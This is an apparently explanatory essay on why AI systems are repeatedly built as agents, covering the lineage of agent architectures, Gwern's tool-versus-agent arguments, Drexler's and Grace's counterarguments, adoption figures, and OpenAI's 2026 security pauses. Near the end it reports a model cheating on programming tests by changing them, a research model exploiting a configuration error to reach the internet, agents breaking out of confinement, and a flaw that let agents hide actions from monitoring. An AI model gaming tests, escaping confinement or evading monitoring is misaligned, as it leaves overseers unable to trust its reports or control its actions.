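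From 1995, students also learned to see the whole field in terms of agents. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, which became the standard, presented the problem of AI as describing and building agents that perceive and act. It taught search, logic and learning as parts of that project. Researchers trained this way could build an agent around a new technique without thinking of a particular older system.

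### What language-model agents took from Soar

Language models offer the best chance of an independent case, because their core technique came from predicting text and had nothing to do with robots or planning. Sumers, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*, nevertheless connect them to Soar. Their framework, CoALA, starts from the early use of production rules to rewrite strings of symbols. A rule such as

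*XYZ* → *XWZ*

replaces *Y* with *W*. A language model that continues the prompt *X* with the text *Y* applies the rule *X* → *XY*, except that it gives a probability to each possible *Y*. Soar uses its decision cycle to control which actions its rules lead to, and Sumers and colleagues propose similar controls for language models. CoALA describes an agent by its working and long-term memories, its internal and external actions, and the procedure that chooses between them.

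Sumers and colleagues say they took principles for CoALA from cognitive architectures, so agents built on CoALA can't count as independent of Soar. But ReAct, WebGPT and the first loops around GPT-3 came before CoALA, which only classified earlier agents in retrospect.

Comparing details gives some idea of whether ReAct descends from Soar or BDI agents. Two systems that share arbitrary features are more likely to be related than two that share only what the task requires. ReAct shares the cycle of observing, deciding and acting with both Soar and BDI agents. But it lacks Soar's preferences and impasses, and it has no separate step in which the agent commits to a plan and later reconsiders it, as BDI agents do. Researchers who know the older architectures well have suggested adding such a step, which would hardly be necessary if ReAct had been based on Soar or BDI designs.

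Language-model agents did inherit from other work. The ReAct paper describes its agent in the usual reinforcement learning terms of observations, actions and a policy. Shunyu Yao and Karthik Narasimhan, who co-wrote it, also worked on WebShop, Reflexion, SWE-agent and CoALA, so these systems from 2022 to 2024 were far from independent.

Developers have continued to borrow from earlier work. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) reports that designs from cognitive models and older algorithms have begun to spread into language agents, and recommends using more of them. The more developers follow this advice, the weaker each new resemblance is as evidence of pressure.

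### Fan and Lan's comparison

Fan and Lan made the most detailed comparison in July 2026. They examined ten families of older architectures, including Soar, ACT-R and BDI, alongside eight general frameworks for running language-model agents and 42 newer systems with more specialised mechanisms. For each pairing of an old mechanism with a modern one, they recorded how the two were related and, on a separate scale, how fully the modern system implemented the mechanism. Their detailed list has 19 entries:

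| Code | Relation between the mechanisms | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | The modern source names the older architecture and connects the mechanism to it | 1 |
| E2 | The working parts and their control correspond | 4 |
| E3 | Both solve the same problem, but with a materially different organisation | 13 |
| E4 | The structures are similar, and the search found no evidence of transfer | 1 |

The only E1 entry covers hybrids that openly combine BDI with a language model. The entry comparing Reflexion's written notes on failed attempts with the rules Soar learns by chunking is rated E3.

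Fan and Lan conclude that modern agents often acquired such mechanisms "through independent convergence rather than documented inheritance". Their codes are better evidence that inheritance is undocumented than that the convergence was independent. E2 and E3 describe only how closely two mechanisms correspond, so the developers may still have read the earlier work. Even E4 means only that a search found no evidence of transfer, and developers often pick up ideas from courses, colleagues or software without citing a source.

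One E2 entry shows how a common origin can go unrecorded. It pairs LIDA, an older architecture, with a recent system called Global Workspace Agents. In both, pieces of information compete for a small shared workspace, and the winner becomes available to every part of the system. LIDA implements the psychologist Bernard Baars's global workspace theory, and the newer system's name suggests that it draws on the same theory. If so, both come from Baars's theory, whether or not either cites the other.

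The review is a preprint. A single coder assigned its provisional codes, and Fan and Lan acknowledge that nobody has independently checked them yet. A second coder might disagree with some of them. For example, Fan and Lan illustrate E4 with the match between AIOS, which schedules language-model agents, and EPIC, a model of the timing of human thought and movement, but they list it as E3 in their results. They also searched for modern systems with terms from the older mechanisms, such as "global workspace" and "intention". Such a search will mostly find systems that resemble the old ones, and they make no claim about how common the resemblance is.

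The five cases probably come from two or three lineages. Shakey and Soar belong to one, and BDI agents are at least closely related to them. Reinforcement learning is separate, and language-model agents combine a new core technique with ideas from both older lineages. With the invented ratios above, the combined evidence is therefore much nearer to 9 to 1 than to 243 to 1.

### Cases chosen because they are agents

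The calculation also assumes that nobody chose the cases because they fitted the pattern. Lists of multiple inventions have the same weakness. As an essay quoted on the blog (Roughly) Daily points out, many examples show that multiple invention isn't especially rare, but they don't give its rate. Finding the rate also requires counting the inventions that only one person made.

Omitted cases can matter more than the ones on the list. Suppose nine in ten techniques produce a successful agent when the pressure exists, and three in ten do so without it. A technique that produces no successful agent is then evidence against the hypothesis by 0.7/0.1, or 7 to 1. Three independent failures count against it by 343 to 1, which outweighs the 243 to 1 in its favor from five independent successes. AlphaFold and the AIFS weather model are obvious candidates for such failures, though the result depends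 on which techniques one counts and how long one gives them to produce an agent.

A loose definition of "agent" can make more cases count as successes. Biology has a similar problem. In *What does convergent evolution mean?*, Stayton (2015) warns that inconsistent definitions of convergence have compromised what biologists infer from it. In 1972 Newell and Simon illustrated production rules with a thermostat. Its four rules turned the furnace on below 70 degrees, turned it off above 72, did nothing in between, and called for repairs and switched on an electric heater below freezing. Sumers and colleagues call this a "thermostat agent". If a thermostat counts as an agent, production rules produced one in 1972, about 15 years before Soar had a camera or an arm.

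Later labels can also make two systems look more alike than they are. Generative Agents (2023) filled a simulated village with characters run by a language model. The characters stored observations and summarised them. The developers did not call this an episodic memory, the term for a person's memory of past events, but other researchers often cite it as one. Unlike people, the characters could not deliberately search for a particular memory, and they formed their summaries on a fixed schedule.

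### The mind as a common model

Even lineages that never borrowed from each other may share a source in the behavior of people and other animals. Newell adopted production rules to describe how people solve problems. Bratman studied how people keep to their plans, and Thorndike studied how animals learn. The ReAct paper compares the model's thoughts to the inner speech of a person cooking, who notes between steps what to do next. Language models also learn from text written by people pursuing goals, so they pick up some of this human behavior before anyone adds an agent loop.

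People and animals perceive, choose and act, so researchers who try to reproduce what they do will arrive at agents whatever technique they use. The recurrence of agents would then reflect the researchers' aim more than any property of the techniques. If so, techniques with no human or animal model should become agents less often. AlphaFold and AIFS fit this prediction, since people don't work out protein structures or the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead just by thinking. But translation programs also remained tools, even though people have long translated.

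## The forces that favour agents, and what holds them back

The wish to imitate people and animals may explain why researchers kept building agents, but a company that already has a working tool needs another reason to switch to an agent. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern argues that people slow down any system that has to wait for them, and that a program learns and reasons better when it can choose its own actions.

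### The person in the loop

The economic argument has four steps:

1. People want results, and an answer is only a substitute. Someone using image-recognition software wants to find a particular photo, not to have accurate labels.
2. If a person has to approve or carry out every action, that person limits how fast the whole process can run.
3. The limit matters more as the program improves, because the person accounts for a growing share of the delay and the mistakes.
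4. Some users will therefore remove the person, and competition in markets and in war will penalise those who don't.

Gwern concludes that people will systematically prefer agents to tools "unless they're considerably worse".

The second step relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about speeding up one part of a process. If a part takes up a fraction *f* of the total time and becomes *k* times faster, the whole process becomes *S* times faster, where

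*S* = 1 / [(1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*]

However large *k* is, *S* cannot exceed 1/(1 − *f*). Gwern's example is a trading program whose human overseer causes half the delay in each decision. The program's share *f* is then 0.5, so even an infinitely fast program would only double the overall speed.

The third step follows from the same formula. Suppose a program takes nine minutes to prepare a refund and a clerk takes one minute to approve it. Removing the approval would save 10% of the time. If a newer program prepares the refund in one minute, removing the approval would save half the time.

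Gwern describes such a shift in "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players who were not grandmasters left most of the play to several programs and picked from their suggestions. From about 2007, the human players' mistakes, some as trivial as a misplaced click, increasingly decided the games. The players' main remaining job was preparing the opening moves.

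But Amdahl's law applies only to steps that have to wait for one another. A clerk can approve one refund while the program prepares the next, or check only a sample. The argument is strongest where the situation changes faster than a person can respond, as prices do in high-frequency trading. At Sydney airport, where OASIS recommended landing times, the controller usually had minutes to decide, so keeping a person in charge did little harm.

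Those are also the situations where a person has the least chance to stop a mistake. In 2012 faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. Gwern mentions the case as a natural result of a business where no firm could stay profitable with many people in the loop.

### Choosing what to learn from

The other argument is that a program needs fewer examples to learn from if it picks them itself, because some examples are much more useful than others. Researchers call this method active learning.

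Suppose engineers want to know, to the nearest degree, at what temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees a type of seal fails. If they fix all the tests in advance, they need about a thousand, one for each degree. A program that chooses each test after seeing the last result can start at 500 degrees, go to 250 or 750, and keep halving the range. It needs ten tests, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. In general, reducing the error to a fraction ε of the range takes roughly log₂(1/ε) tests this way, instead of 1/ε.

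A program that acts can also fill gaps in data that people collected. Strong Go players avoid certain strategies because they are hopeless, so a network trained only on their games may respond badly when an opponent tries one. A network that plays its own games can encounter these strategies and learn to answer them.

But Gwern uses "action" very broadly. His examples include a network's choice of which part of an image to process, how long to keep computing, and how far to adjust its weights during training. These choices change nothing outside the computation, so they make a network an agent only in a loose sense that would also cover a program refining its estimate of a square root. Choosing which seal to test next, by contrast, affects the world and brings back new information.

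AlphaGo supports the argument, since playing against itself made it much stronger than imitating people had. Language models fit it less easily, because they acquired most of their general ability from a fixed collection of text and reinforcement learning came afterwards. This order fits another remark in the essay, where Gwern calls reinforcement learning "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch" but the least bad way to learn to control something complex.

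### Why the option of doing nothing is not enough

Gwern adds what he calls a "trivial proof" that an agent can always match or beat a tool. An agent can decline to do anything except give answers, in which case it behaves like a tool. Let *T* be the set of policies open to a tool, *A* the larger set open to an agent, and *V*(π) the value of a policy π. Then

max *V*(π) over *A* ≥ max *V*(π) over *T*

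because every policy in *T* is also in *A*.

The proof requires the agent to have enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. It also requires a long enough horizon, meaning that the agent will be in use long enough for the benefits of trying things out to outweigh the drawbacks.

Even when both conditions hold, the inequality compares the best policy in each set, whereas users get the policy that training happened to produce. They also have to pay for checking, security and liability. An agent is worth choosing only if

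*V*(π_A) − *C*_A > *V*(π_T) − *C*_T

where π_A and π_T are the policies that training produced, and *C*_A and *C*_T are these additional costs. Nothing in the proof prevents *C*_A from being much larger than *C*_T.

Suppose an agent pays 200 invoices and saves a company five minutes on each, or 1,000 minutes in total. Two of the invoices are fraudulent, and recovering the money takes 600 minutes each time, so the company ends up 200 minutes worse off. The agent was free to decline both payments, but it would have had to recognise the fraud to know that it should. Eric Horvitz's threshold for acting without asking accounts for such losses, but the proof does not.

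Gwern also acknowledges that agents are harder to build and can take far more computing power to train. He accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop their adoption, although he thinks "the pressure will always be there".

### Plans that include the planner

Gwern's arguments concern what users and developers would choose. In *Tools want to become agents*, Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, argues that a tool might itself recommend being turned into an agent. Suppose someone asks a very capable tool for the best way to reach a goal with the resources they control. The tool is one of those resources, and perhaps the most effective, so for almost any goal the best plan could be to turn the tool into an agent that pursues it. This need not be explicit in the plan, which might involve copying the software into another design, or arranging for people to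 consult the tool constantly and follow its advice.

In the discussion that followed, one commenter objected that a tool told to do a limited job and stop would do so. Armstrong replied that a tool can stop after suggesting a plan, but the plan itself can be one that turns the tool into an agent. The commenter answered that Google Maps doesn't give directions to Timbuktu when somebody asks for the way to Tunbridge Wells.

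The answer works for Google Maps because its search covers only roads and other transport. Armstrong's argument requires a planner that can consider almost any course of action, including changes to its own software. A language model comes closer to such a planner. If a company asks one how to deal with thousands of customer e-mails, its answer may well be to connect a language model to the mailbox. But somebody at the company still has to accept the suggestion, so the argument returns to whether an agent is worth its cost. Armstrong presented his case as a toy example and said the real question was how far it generalised.

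### Three reasons to expect planners

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, examined the incentives more cautiously in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He was concerned with advanced systems that make and carry out plans using a broad understanding of the world and their own place in it. This is a narrower category than agents in general, and a thermostat or a Soar program for stacking blocks would not qualify. Carlsmith gave three reasons why developers might build such systems:

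- **Usefulness.** Running a company or a scientific experiment involves choosing actions for their likely results, as do many of the smaller tasks within it.
- **Available techniques.** Developers often have little training data for a particular task. The cheapest way to automate many such tasks may be to train a general planner and then adapt it.
- **By-products of training.** A network trained for something else, such as predicting text, might start to plan internally without its designers intending this or even noticing.

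Carlsmith illustrated the role of available techniques with an example about wooden tables. If flammable wood is the only cheap material, people who want tables create an incentive to make flammable ones, even if they would prefer tables that don't burn.

He put the most weight on usefulness, but he warned against assuming that an AI needs the abilities people use for the same task. He thought such predictions had a poor record, and that self-driving cars, for example, managed without much understanding of the overall situation.

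Carlsmith also considered how separate tools could together form an agent. To automate a chief executive's planning, one program might propose plans, a second predict their effect on earnings, a third judge whether people would consider the plans legal and ethical, and a fourth divide the chosen plan into tasks. The whole arrangement pursues the company's success even if no single program does. People could perform some steps as a safeguard, but he expected pressure to remove those people as the other steps became faster.

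The language-model agents that followed fit Carlsmith's first two reasons better than his third. Developers wanted agents for programming and office work, and the available technique made them easy to try. However, developers took a different route from the one he described, training a general text predictor first and teaching it to act later. The third reason, that agency might arise as a by-product, fits less well because GPT-3's training gave it knowledge useful for planning but not an agent loop. Somebody had to write a program to run its commands.

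Training can still produce unwanted behaviour in an agent. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an article on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a book about AI risk, describes how Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes cheated on programming tasks by returning the answers the tests expected or by changing the tests. Anthropic had built the model to work as a programming agent but had not asked for the cheating, which was a by-product of training.

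### Services instead of agents

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, argued that competition does not require powerful agents with broad goals. He reasoned that people value AI for services such as driving a car, designing a spacecraft or proving a theorem, and that no single service needs every ability. If AI systems can also develop new services on request, the collection can become as general as any single agent. Drexler called this model comprehensive AI services. Developers could test its parts separately and have competing systems check one another's work.

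He also disputed that people would have to give up control to keep pace. He said they could guide and monitor fast research from outside its central loop, without approving each step.

Drexler and Gwern disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Drexler objected mainly to an agent that improves itself and pursues open-ended goals, and the services he proposed include agents with limited tasks. A program that books one flight and then stops fits his model. He also expected somebody to build the more dangerous kind unless others prevented it, because so many people wanted to see it built.

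Drexler's description of AI as a range of services has held up fairly well. People use language models for translation, programming and many other jobs, and developers often divide a large task among agents with limited roles. But he had specialised systems in mind and expected a general agent to require conceptual breakthroughs. A single language model turned out to perform many of the services, so developers could build a fairly general agent by giving it tools and running it in a loop.

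Katja Grace, who founded the research project AI Impacts, pointed out in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) that economic pressure toward goal-directed systems might be real but too weak to matter. She also noted that there are incentives against such systems, since employers often prefer staff who follow rules predictably to staff who pursue the company's success in unexpected ways.

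She also argued that people keep improving because their tools do. An agent that made art in late 2022 would have been much faster than a person in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than a person using the art software of 2022. The agent's advantage should be greatest in short, fast tasks, where using a separate tool isn't worth the effort. Someone who is good at mental arithmetic may save money on groceries, but for a large financial decision, fetching a calculator is worth the effort. If she was right, agents would handle rapid interactions, while people with tools would do most of the large, important tasks, such as advanced science.

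One possible reply is advanced chess, where better programs eventually made the human partner a source of errors. Programming agents also count against her prediction about the length of tasks. They have done well on software tasks that take people hours, while computer-use agents have struggled with tasks that need quick reactions, such as closing a moving pop-up.

Grace's argument about trust has held up better. She expected users to prefer people with tools over an agent when they couldn't be sure what the agent would do and the difference in ability was small. OpenAI acknowledged this problem by making Operator ask before placing an order.

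### Adoption without a clear gain in earnings

If agents give companies the advantage Gwern describes, it should eventually appear in their earnings. McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026*, from August, found that 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding agents beyond trials, up from 27% a year earlier. But only 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on their earnings before interest and tax, little changed from the year before.

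These two figures don't show whether the companies scaling agents were the ones that reported the gains. New software can take years to pay off, and a company may have to adopt it just to keep up with competitors. Still, the survey is better evidence that companies expect agents to be useful than that agents have already made them more profitable.

Sellers encouraged such expectations. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in January 2025 that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produced. *If Anyone Builds It* also cites announcements by Microsoft, Google and xAI, and argues that developers build agents because users want them and investors are excited about them. Investors' enthusiasm can by itself lead several companies to build agents at the same time, whether or not those agents are better than the tools they replace.

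Anthropic's Economic Index gives some evidence of how often users hand a task to Claude rather than work on it with Claude. In August 2025, people using the Claude app handed over the task in 49% of conversations and worked with Claude in 47%. By November, handing over had fallen to 45% and working together had risen to 52%, according to the January 2026 edition. Business customers whose own software sent requests to Claude handed over the task in 77% of cases in August.

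Delegation was therefore most common where a company had already built Claude into a program, and it did not rise steadily among people using the app. These figures don't measure the use of agents directly, because someone who asks for a translation and accepts the first version has delegated the whole task but still used Claude as a tool.

### Security and the September pause

A model that can run commands needs stronger confinement than one that only writes answers, because its mistakes can reach other computers. OpenAI had to deal with this several times in 2026, after some of its agents did things they were not permitted to do.

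In August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models OpenAI intended to release. The company used the time to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold while it tested safeguards on smaller runs.

In September a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. In response, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. The Press Trust of India reported that the pause also covered running those models with tools, which the company defined broadly.

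That pause ended on 1 October, when OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of the models, according to a company statement quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI now bars internet access during reinforcement learning. Before resuming, it had teams of agents try to break out of their confinement. Some succeeded by using previously unknown software flaws, which OpenAI then fixed.

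The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, found a further weakness, which agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this. OpenAI had also informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

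Much of this expense comes from letting a model act, so it is one of the costs that Gwern's proof omits. So far it has delayed agents but has not made OpenAI return to tool AIs. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol less than seven weeks after training resumed. The security work also created a use for agents, since OpenAI relied on them to test its defences.

### Laws that keep a person involved

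Some laws limit how far a company can remove people from decisions. With some exceptions, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to have software alone make decisions that significantly affect them, such as refusing a loan. The EU's AI Act will also require developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee and stop them, but this requirement does not yet apply.

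Such a duty weakens the economic argument for agents where it applies to every competitor. If the law forbids all banks to remove the person from a decision, no bank can gain an advantage by doing so, and the delay the person adds affects them all.

But the law can't ensure that the person thinks much about the decision. Gwern saw signs that work pressure was gradually turning the people who oversaw US military drones into rubber stamps. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a civilian version of this problem in 2023, when it ruled that a credit agency's score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A program that returns a score is a tool, but the court considered how much the score determined the outcome.

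A company that uses an AI tool can still be liable for the tool's mistakes. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the airline's chatbot misinformed him about a discount. An agent that could change bookings and issue refunds, as well as answer questions, would have had more ways to make a costly mistake.

### Different forces in different decades

The agents of each era had similar loops, but the reasons for building them varied:

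| Agents | What fits | What does not fit |
|---|---|---|
| Shakey | Researchers' aims and military interest | Saving time, since a person could move the boxes faster |
| Remote Agent | Slow radio contact and the cost of ground staff | Learning through action |
| Soar and ACT-R | The wish to model a whole mind | Competition with tools, except in combat simulation |
| BDI agents | Conditions that change while a plan is under way | Removing the person, as OASIS left the controller in charge |
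| Software agents of the 1990s | Users' lack of time and attention | A clear advantage over browsers and search engines |
| Deep reinforcement-learning agents | Learning through action | Practical demand, since most of them played games |
| Language-model and computer-use agents | Usefulness and a cheap general technique | An agent loop arising as an accident of training |

The human bottleneck best explains TacAir-Soar and Remote Agent, since waiting for a person's approval could have taken too long in both cases.

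The software agents of the 1990s are the most useful comparison with those of 2026. Pattie Maes argued for them in 1997 on grounds close to the economic argument Gwern made later, but most people kept using their existing tools. The need she described was much the same in the 2020s, so a better core technique probably explains the wider adoption of the later agents more than stronger demand does.
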